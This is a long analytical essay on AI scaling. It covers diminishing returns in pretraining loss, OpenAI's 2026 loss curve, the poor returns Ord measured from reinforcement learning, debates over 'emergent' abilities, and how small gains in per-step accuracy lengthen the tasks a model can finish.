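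Returns diminish whether measured by total or reducible loss. The last column is the same for both, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the size of a fall, and each entry is about 15 times smaller than the one above it. If loss falls as compute to the power −c, the reduction from one more unit of compute shrinks as compute to the power −(1+c). For any positive c, a tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts this marginal return by a factor of more than ten, about 11 with the 2020 exponent and 15 with the corrected Chinchilla exponent. The law with the faster fall in reducible loss also has the faster decline in marginal returns, because more of the improvement comes early.

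Neither law determines how much a given fall in loss is worth. Under the 2020 law, benefits would have to grow as the 20th power of Ord's accuracy to grow in proportion to compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, they would have to grow only as about the 5.6th power of the reciprocal of reducible loss. Much of the difference between these exponents comes from the choice of measure.

Averaging over tokens also makes improvements look small. The first tenfold step in the table lowers loss by 0.053 per token, which adds up to 5.3 over a passage of 100 tokens. Because loss is the negative natural logarithm of probability, the larger model assigns the passage about 200 times the probability that Chinchilla does.

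The position of the floor is uncertain. The original fit leaves Chinchilla with about 0.25 of reducible loss, while the corrected fit, based on much the same data, leaves it with 0.16, about a third less. Frontier runs now use thousands of times more compute than the experiments behind either fit. The smooth curves have held over a wide range, but extending them to the next hundredfold increase is still extrapolation.

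### The disappointing models of late 2024

In November 2024, it seemed to many people that the scaling curves no longer held. Bloomberg's report about Orion, which set off the exchange between Sumner and Gwern, was one of several suggesting this. Reuters reported that month that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and an early advocate of scaling, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

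OpenAI released Orion, its largest model at the time, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Many users found GPT-4.5 a little better to talk to but hard to justify at that price. By then OpenAI had also released o1, a smaller model that reasoned at length before answering and did far better at mathematics. GPT-4.5 became the standard example of the gains from scaling running out.

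Mowshowitz points out that in the loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-4.5 (Orion) scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a much later model. Orion was therefore clearly better at predicting text than the models before it, and the disappointment was in what that improvement did for users and what they had to pay for it. This answers part of the question that Gwern said nobody could answer from press reports. It doesn't show whether Orion's loss was as low as its compute should have made it, because OpenAI has not said how much compute Orion used.

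### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to argue that AI developers should adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He sees most other techniques as ways to use the resulting intelligence.

OpenAI measured all its models on one fixed collection of text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. All these losses are well below Chinchilla's floor of 1.82 because computer code is more repetitive than ordinary prose and so has a lower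 floor. Losses on different collections of text are not comparable.

Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines, which meet in February 2026, to the losses of 13 models. That is a small sample for estimating a bend and two slopes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

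Even the bottom of that range is surprising, because steady scaling should flatten the curve and OpenAI's got steeper. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, if a company increased its compute fivefold every year, each year's fall in loss would be about 25% smaller than the last.

The jump is also larger than it looks, because a small fall in loss takes a large multiple of compute. As a rough illustration, if the 2020 exponent applied to OpenAI's code and the loss started at 0.9, the earlier yearly fall of 0.022 would take 1.6 times the effective compute, while the later yearly fall of 0.156 would take about 45 times. It's hard to see how any company could go from one rate to the other through ordinary budget growth.

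A backlog of delayed progress could explain the steep stretch in METR's chart. gw, whose account of two lost years came up earlier, bases this explanation on timing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known internally as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together, and Spud dates from about March 2026, close to where the chart bends. The model behind GPT-6.2 came some five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more bigger runs on chips it had already accumulated. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. If it's right, the steep stretch is partly delayed progress catching up, and it shouldn't be extrapolated far into the future.

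How OpenAI measured loss could also have changed the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary produces fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01 even if the model predicted the code just as well. An uncorrected change would have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the early years look flatter than they were. But it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also admits that its test collection is small.

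A developer can also lower its loss on a test made only of code by training on more code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous choices that pretraining teams work on. Some of the fall since February may therefore reflect a change in OpenAI's training data rather than a general improvement in prediction.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, provides a partial check. Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster fall there in 2026 too, though a less distinct one. It is less distinct partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account, in which OpenAI had a problem of its own to fix, and counts against the idea that pretraining everywhere had reached a plateau in 2024.

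OpenAI's chart shows only dates, so none of this measures the return on compute. Isolating the effect of compute requires a series of models trained by the same method at different scales, like those of Kaplan and Hoffmann. Marginal returns could diminish exactly as the scaling laws predict and still produce a steep fall over time, if the inputs grew fast enough.

Even if we knew the compute, we could not forecast the next step, because the floor for OpenAI's code is unknown. As an illustration, we can apply the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, although it comes from a different kind of text. If the floor were 0.5, going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken about 13 times the effective compute, and going on to 0.69 would take another 6 times. With a floor of 0.6, the figures would be 41 and 25. The losses OpenAI has published so far fit either floor, but the next step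 would require a compute multiplier about four times as large with the higher one.

### Gains that loss does not show

Techkoll reports that the sharp break in loss doesn't show up in measures of ability, although it should if lower loss brings more ability. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index bends upwards in early 2026. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens of output, as when they work through a problem at length. Benchmark scores depend on both skills, but pretraining loss reflects only the first. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of output before 2026 and more from better prediction afterwards, the indexes could rise steadily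 while the loss curve bent.

The step from GPT-4o to o3 is the clearest case of ability growing while loss does not fall. Lorica's scores for the two models are 22 points apart and appear to be on Epoch's index. If so, models that do not reason at length, which gain 6 points a year, would take more than three and a half years to improve as much. o3 came out less than a year after GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the faster rise of the index also roughly coincides with the leading companies' growing focus on reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scores 152 on the index, although its pretraining loss was close to GPT-4's.

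Training a model to reason well can greatly improve what it does with an hour of work while leaving its loss almost unchanged. This is because loss measures only how well the model guesses the next token, with no chance to draft, check its work or try another approach. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce the loss.

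The chief scientists of the two companies draw different lessons from this. Pachocki treats prediction as the source of a model's intelligence and the later stages as the means of using it. Techkoll quotes Kaplan as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on Epoch's index with almost no change in loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a better predictor may be easier to train by reinforcement. But if Kaplan is right, the scaling laws for loss describe diminishing returns in only one of the stages on which developers spend compute, and the other stage needs its own curve.

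### How reinforcement learning scales

Ord tried to draw that curve in October 2025 and found it worse than the one for pretraining. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One plots accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used at inference. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that the axes were logarithmic and that each covered about a hundredfold range.

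Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, or about 16 points for each tenfold increase. At roughly half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times.

OpenAI's launch video for o3 included a longer version of the chart, covering the training of both o1 and o3. In that chart, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%, close to Ord's rule. Ord also compared the finished models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 could roughly match it by using three times as many tokens. o3 needed a similar multiple to match GPT-5 on tests of science and software engineering. The GPT-5 comparison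 is weaker support because OpenAI hadn't said how much reinforcement learning that model received, and Ord inferred a tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern.

Ord attributes the poor returns from reinforcement learning to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text. In reinforcement learning, it may generate thousands of tokens and get a training signal only for whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

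Even so, the first gains cost developers little, because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. In the table, which follows Ord's reasoning, the cost of pretraining is one unit, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about 15 points on the benchmark.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in total | Extra compute per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
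| 0.01 | 1.01 | | |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.09-fold | 0.006 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.8-fold | 0.06 |
| 10 | 11.00 | 5.5-fold | 0.6 |

Marginal returns fall tenfold with each tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning. The first increase adds only 9% to the total cost, so hardly anyone would notice, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its spending on reinforcement learning had already caught up with its spending on pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase remained.

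Ord also estimated how much more compute it would take to make a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through reinforcement learning alone. He estimated that leap at about 100 times the pretraining compute and, drawing on earlier research that included Andy Jones's work on the board game Hex, assumed that 1,000 times the inference compute would achieve about the same. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord estimated that for a company already at Grok 4's level, this training would use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

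The estimate for a single benchmark is much firmer than the million-fold figure. It rests on published curves, though Ord had to read them without numbers. The million-fold figure combines three exchange rates from different models and tasks, one of them from a board game, and an error in any of them gets multiplied. The compute needed to climb from 20% to 80% also depends partly on the test. AIME scores can't exceed 100%, and Ord takes the straight line to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. A developer that has nearly solved AIME will train on harder problems, where accuracy starts low again, and the AIME curve doesn't show how much compute that climb will take. The curves date from 2024 and 2025, so they also leave out later improvements in reinforcement learning methods, which would shift them just as better methods shift the pretraining curve.

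Ord's alternative to training was to let models think for longer, which raises performance more steeply as compute grows. But while a developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over every customer, it pays for longer reasoning each time someone asks a question. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its best performance, every answer at that level costs 30 times as much, however many answers the developer sells. Ord concluded that companies might no longer be able to use more compute to make models more intelligent, only to have them spend longer on each problem.

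Ord reached this conclusion when the scaling of pretraining seemed to have stalled. About four months later, OpenAI's loss began its steep fall. The diminishing returns he measured in reinforcement learning may well be real, but a company facing them could shift its spending to pretraining, where two years of improvements were still unused. Such a shift would fit the steady rise of the capability indexes through 2026, but the rise would also fit if reinforcement learning had kept producing gains and the lower loss had added little so far. To tell which happened, one would need to know how much compute went into each stage of each model, and OpenAI's chart doesn't include it.

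## What counts as a new ability

Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, but the argument that benefits keep pace with cost depends on what a model can do. Its second premise is that each step in scale brings qualitatively new abilities. Supporters of this premise often cite research on "emergent" abilities, and critics often cite research that seems to explain emergence away. Much of this research is less directly relevant to the premise than it seems, because researchers use "emergent" in at least three ways.

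### Three meanings of "emergent"

People sometimes call an ability new when small and medium-sized models all score about as well as guessing would and a larger one suddenly scores far better. Sometimes they mean that nobody predicted the gain from the results of smaller models. And sometimes they mean that the ability is different in kind, so that no number of copies of an earlier model could replace it, however long they ran, as some people say of stealth in military aircraft.

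Suppose a model's score on a test unexpectedly rises from 11% to 60% in one generation. If the older model could also solve 60% of the problems with eight tries at each, the ability isn't qualitatively new. Now suppose scores rise by a point or two a year until one model can do a job that no older model can do, however much is spent on running it. That ability is new, even though the scores rose gradually and predictably.

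The argument depends only on an ability being qualitatively new. Copies of an older model can't supply such an ability, so they don't cap the new model's price. This is true whether or not the score rose suddenly or anyone predicted it.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives an unusually clear example of a new ability. It describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. A thousand copies of a network with too few layers would all fail. Extra running time might still help, because a model that writes out intermediate steps passes its text through all its layers again for each new token.

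### The 2022 catalogue

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could therefore predict it by extrapolating from smaller models. In practice, they looked for scores that stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it, so their examples mostly show sudden, unexpected gains.

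One arithmetic task was to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores didn't rise until 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

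Another task, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, means different things in "river bank" and "bank loan". GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected its design was the cause and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But more scale was enough for Google's PaLM, which later beat chance without that redesign, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

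Wei and colleagues thought that the same ability could appear at different scales in different models. On 14 tasks, the largest versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better, even though it was smaller and used less training compute. They suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this. A smaller model trained differently may therefore gain an ability that first appeared in a large one.

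### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They suppose that loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p that a model gets a given token right rises smoothly too. But if an answer has L tokens and the grader gives credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly p^L, which can stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb quickly.

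The table applies this formula to a ten-token answer, assuming that errors on different tokens are independent.

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens expected | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 19.7% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 in three equal steps, the expected number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, but the share of entirely correct answers rises by 9 points, then 15, then 25. When a model rarely succeeds, the test may be too small to detect the ability at all. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

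Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. First, they had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, performance jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than expected by chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

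Second, they examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring methods showed any sign of jumps, which should appear under most reasonable methods if they were a property of the models. More than 92% of the examples in a hand-labelled list came from two methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option first. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

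Third, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only reconstructions whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a set correctly.

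This is strong evidence that a jump on a chart need not come from a sudden change in the model, though Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility of sudden changes. An all-or-nothing score is still the better measure for some purposes. For example, an accountant who needs a ten-digit total can't use one with nine correct digits. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score depends on what people want, and that human preferences may have thresholds.

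The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but improves gradually under a finer one. The finer score removes the jump and may make the gain easier to forecast, but it can't show whether the ability is qualitatively new.

The study also found that small models sometimes got the whole answer right, which is the more serious challenge to the second premise. If an older model succeeds even occasionally, and someone can recognize the successes, it may match the newer model through repeated attempts.

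### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim that an ability is emergent is stronger if the result holds when the scoring method, test questions and prompts change, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind the ability. Some of the later evidence holds when the scoring method changes.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared ability with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 sets of tasks. On eight of these, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models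 of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

They then rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold but never fell below 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without learning anything about which answers were right. This may explain some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found with the Brier score.

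In Du and colleagues' results, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. A small model can therefore gain these abilities if it trains on enough text to cross the threshold. But a model's loss is fixed once its training ends, and making copies of the model doesn't lower it. Since loss falls predictably with compute, a threshold in loss also implies a threshold in compute for any given training method. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used.

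Whether a model learns an ability can also depend on luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to do addition and tested on numbers of unfamiliar length. Models that differed only in their random training seed fell into separate clusters of good and bad performance, even under a continuous measure. Each point on Wei and colleagues' charts is a single model, so some of the jumps between neighbouring points may reflect a lucky or unlucky training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that appeared together in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produced.

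### Why larger models learn rare tasks

These results show that abrupt changes can be real, but they don't explain why a larger model would learn something that a smaller one never does. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation and tests it.

Huang and colleagues start from the Chinchilla law, which predicts that more text can't remove the loss caused by a model's limited size. With the corrected Chinchilla values, a model trained on a normal budget reaches a loss that a model about one-seventh its size couldn't reach with any amount of text. They caution that the power laws may not hold at that extreme, and they use the argument only as a reason to look for what the smaller model is missing.

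The first experiment used an artificial setting, in which networks of different widths learned a mixture of 32 simple tasks. Even the small networks could have learned any one of the tasks alone. But a network has room for a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce the average error most. Features for common tasks therefore take up the space first, and small networks do badly on tasks that are rare or need many features.

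Small networks also forget. In one experiment, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps and then supplied all the missed examples at once, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. A narrow network learned some of the task but lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. A wider one retained part of what it had learned and built on it the next time the examples appeared.

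Huang and colleagues then repeated the test with real language models, training OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed two invented tasks into the ordinary text. One was to learn a hidden order among 100 arbitrary tokens, and the other was modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. They kept half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing. The frequency of task examples in the training data ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

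Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. They also did well on examples they had never seen, so they had learned the rule, not just memorized examples. On modular addition, learning the rule required both a larger model and more frequent examples.

The researchers also measured how strongly ordinary text interfered with the hidden-order task. They compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed the relevant neurons with the direction the task required, with zero meaning the two were unrelated. The average was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and below 0.0001 in one with a billion. Training on ordinary text kept disturbing what the smaller model had learned about the task, while the larger model had enough room to keep it.

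This supports the second premise, but only for a fixed mixture of training text. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may be cheaper to teach a task by making it more frequent in that text than by making the model larger, and they note that developers can often teach it to a small model after pretraining. A developer that wants a specific ability may therefore not need a larger model. Size is more useful for the many rare abilities that nobody thinks to train separately. The largest model in the study was tiny by 2026 standards, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how much it contributes in frontier models.

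### Whether new abilities will keep coming

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that the next step in scale might not bring new abilities, even if every past step did. Scaling laws predict how far loss will fall, they argued, but users care about new abilities, and no comparable law governs those. They suspected that language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training text. If so, more text will stop helping once it no longer contains new tasks.

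Du and colleagues, who believe in emergence, also concede that there is no guarantee of new tipping points at larger scales. Wei and colleagues, who believe in it too, add that some abilities may never appear, and that others may appear but level off before they become useful.

The best reply is Gwern's argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that "the last bits are deepest". A model can make large early gains by learning which letters are common and where spaces go. Later gains are much smaller but require more understanding. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that always chooses the right pronoun gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that picks "he" or "she" at random, but any reader would notice the difference. The last things a model learns include tracking who is still alive in a story and following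 the schemes of a dozen people at dinner. A model that keeps getting better at prediction must eventually get some of these right.

Gwern also gives reasons to doubt this. A model might use its extra capacity to memorize more facts, or it might need more text than exists before it learns to reason. The loss curve can't rule out either possibility, because loss might fall when a model memorizes more facts or when it reasons better.

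Huang and colleagues' results strengthen the reply because they show that a small model can fail to learn a task that is present in its training text. Larger models could therefore keep learning tasks that smaller ones missed, even if no new kind of task ever entered the text. Events since 2024 are also evidence against the idea that language models can do little beyond what their training text contains. But none of this guarantees that larger models will keep gaining valuable abilities. The unlearned tasks may run out, or the remaining ones may be worth little, and developers can't predict from past success what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring.

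### The substitution test

One test of whether a newer model's ability is qualitatively new is whether older models could do the same job with more copies, more time and the same tools. If they could, the newer model may still be cheaper or faster, but its ability is not qualitatively new.

The simplest substitute for a better model is repeated attempts with an older one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n. In the table above, the model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 needs eight attempts to match the 60% success rate of the model at 0.95, and the model at 0.50 needs about 935. If the model at 0.95 costs ten times as much per attempt as the other two, matching its success rate is cheaper with the model at 0.80 but more expensive with the model at 0.50.

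Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognize a correct answer. Where that isn't possible, one can choose the most common answer, but that is no better than a guess if the model is guessing, as GPT-3 was on Word in Context. The attempts also have to differ, because more attempts don't help a model that makes the same mistake every time.

In this test, "no number of copies" has to mean no number that anyone could afford to run, which makes newness partly a matter of degree. If the phrase were taken literally, almost no ability would count as new, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, and even a weak one would eventually write a correct proof given endless attempts. But errors compound over long answers, so a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 would need about 10⁹⁷ attempts to get one 1,000-token answer entirely right.

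**Learning from examples in the prompt.** GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not. If one copy of GPT-2 can't pick up the pattern in the examples, more copies are unlikely to help. Researchers could instead train a separate copy for each task, as they commonly did with earlier models. Those copies can replace GPT-3 on tasks someone has prepared for, but not on a task a user has just made up, so by this test the ability was new in 2020.

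Scale probably accounts for most of GPT-3's new abilities. Gwern notes that GPT-3 used a simple design from 2018 and was trained only to predict text, without special training on the tasks. It used no reinforcement learning, and users gave it only a handful of examples when they wanted it to do a task.

Learning from the prompt may lie behind many other abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses criticism that attributes supposedly emergent abilities to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that some break down into memory, knowledge of language and the ability to infer a task from examples. If that is right, Wei and colleagues' long list contains fewer separate abilities than it seems to, which matters because the second premise requires something new at every step.

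Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning improved its answers to mathematical word problems only at around 68 billion parameters. Sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer began to help at the same scale. So smaller models of the time could not make up for their size by writing longer answers or making more attempts. With special training, however, a model with only 40 million parameters could use written steps to add eight-digit numbers, though not to reason in general.

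Reinforcement learning supplied much of the later progress, including much of the step from GPT-4o to o3. But more running time could replace some of these gains. o1 could roughly match o3 by using three times as many tokens, so the step from o1 to o3 fails the substitution test, at least on the benchmarks Ord used. Multi-step reasoning itself, however, was a new ability when it first appeared.

**The proof of the Riemann hypothesis.** The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, except a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He released it as source code for the proof assistant Lean and a four-page note, without a conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof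 of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The code was 17 million lines long, too many for anyone to check by hand. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it within about a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself, and the communities certified it as correct.

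This problem is close to an ideal case for repeated attempts, because a computer can reject every failed proof without human help. Yet it had stayed open for 167 years, including several years in which anyone could run large numbers of language models. It is very hard to believe that any affordable number of copies of GPT-4 would have found the proof.

The comparison with Claude's own earlier attempt is less clear. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) describes how an unreleased research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. It made progress on a related problem, raising the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that, even on a very optimistic view, none of the approaches offered a path to the hypothesis itself. Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic’s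 AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than before, but the proof came just over three months later.

A better model might explain the difference, but so might a larger search or a better idea from a person. The August attempt used about 60 agents at one stage and produced 31 million tokens in total. The November proof has 17 million lines, so unless programs generated much of the code, writing it probably took more tokens than the entire August attempt, although length is a poor guide to difficulty.

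Alpöge's guidance mattered too. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes him saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A proof checker can confirm that the result is correct, but not which of them supplied the decisive ideas. So the proof shows that an expert working with Claude in late 2026 could do something that neither experts alone nor earlier models had managed. Measuring how much of this came from a better model would require giving the August version the same guidance and amount of computing. Separating the effects of scale and reinforcement learning would also require knowing how Anthropic trained both versions.

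## How small gains in accuracy lengthen the tasks a model can finish

The arithmetic that can make a smooth gain in accuracy look like a sudden jump also applies to tasks with hundreds of steps. Some researchers use it to argue that models are becoming much more useful even where their scores seem to be flattening.

Suppose a model gets each step of a job right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. It then finishes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to 0.5 and solving for n gives H, the number of steps the model completes half the time:

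H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69, and at 99.9% it is 693. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the task the model can finish.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy (points) | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 138 |
| 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 |
| 99.875% | 0.125 | 554 |

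Each gain in accuracy doubles the length of the tasks the model can finish, even though it is half the size of the previous gain. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores might think progress was nearly over.

The length of task a model can finish doesn't always keep growing as its accuracy score flattens, though. If one step in 400 goes wrong for a reason that a better model can't fix, such as an ambiguous instruction, accuracy will never pass 99.75% and H will never pass 277. It is hard to tell from a chart whether accuracy is approaching 99.75% or 100%.

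### A job that needs no planning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and tested part of it. They asked whether larger models can finish longer tasks even when those tasks need no knowledge or planning that smaller models lack.

Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −30, a model given "apple" and then "grape" should report 12 and then −18.

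The main experiment used four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

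Within each model family, larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, because no family had more than four sizes. The experiment supports the claim that larger models can finish longer tasks, but it doesn't establish how fast task length grows with compute.

The researchers had the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model answer several times at each turn and took the most common answer. This helped only slightly and did not make the model as reliable as a larger one. The result is weak evidence that a larger model has an advantage that repeated attempts by a smaller one can't match, although a few lines of ordinary code could do the task without error.

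### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes might have caused the drop. To separate these possible causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

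Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this further drop self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from pretraining, since a long list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong one.

Making models larger fixed only the loss of accuracy that came with longer tasks. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the record of their earlier answers had no errors, but wrong answers in the record still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to seek the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of errors. Leaving their earlier reasoning out of the record may also have helped. Telling models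 to recheck their previous answers worked less well, because the checks used up the space available for text and introduced new arithmetic errors.

The researchers also read records of AI agents' failures on three more realistic tests, including shopping on a website and doing household tasks in a simulated home. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because people can often disagree about which step in such tasks was the mistake.

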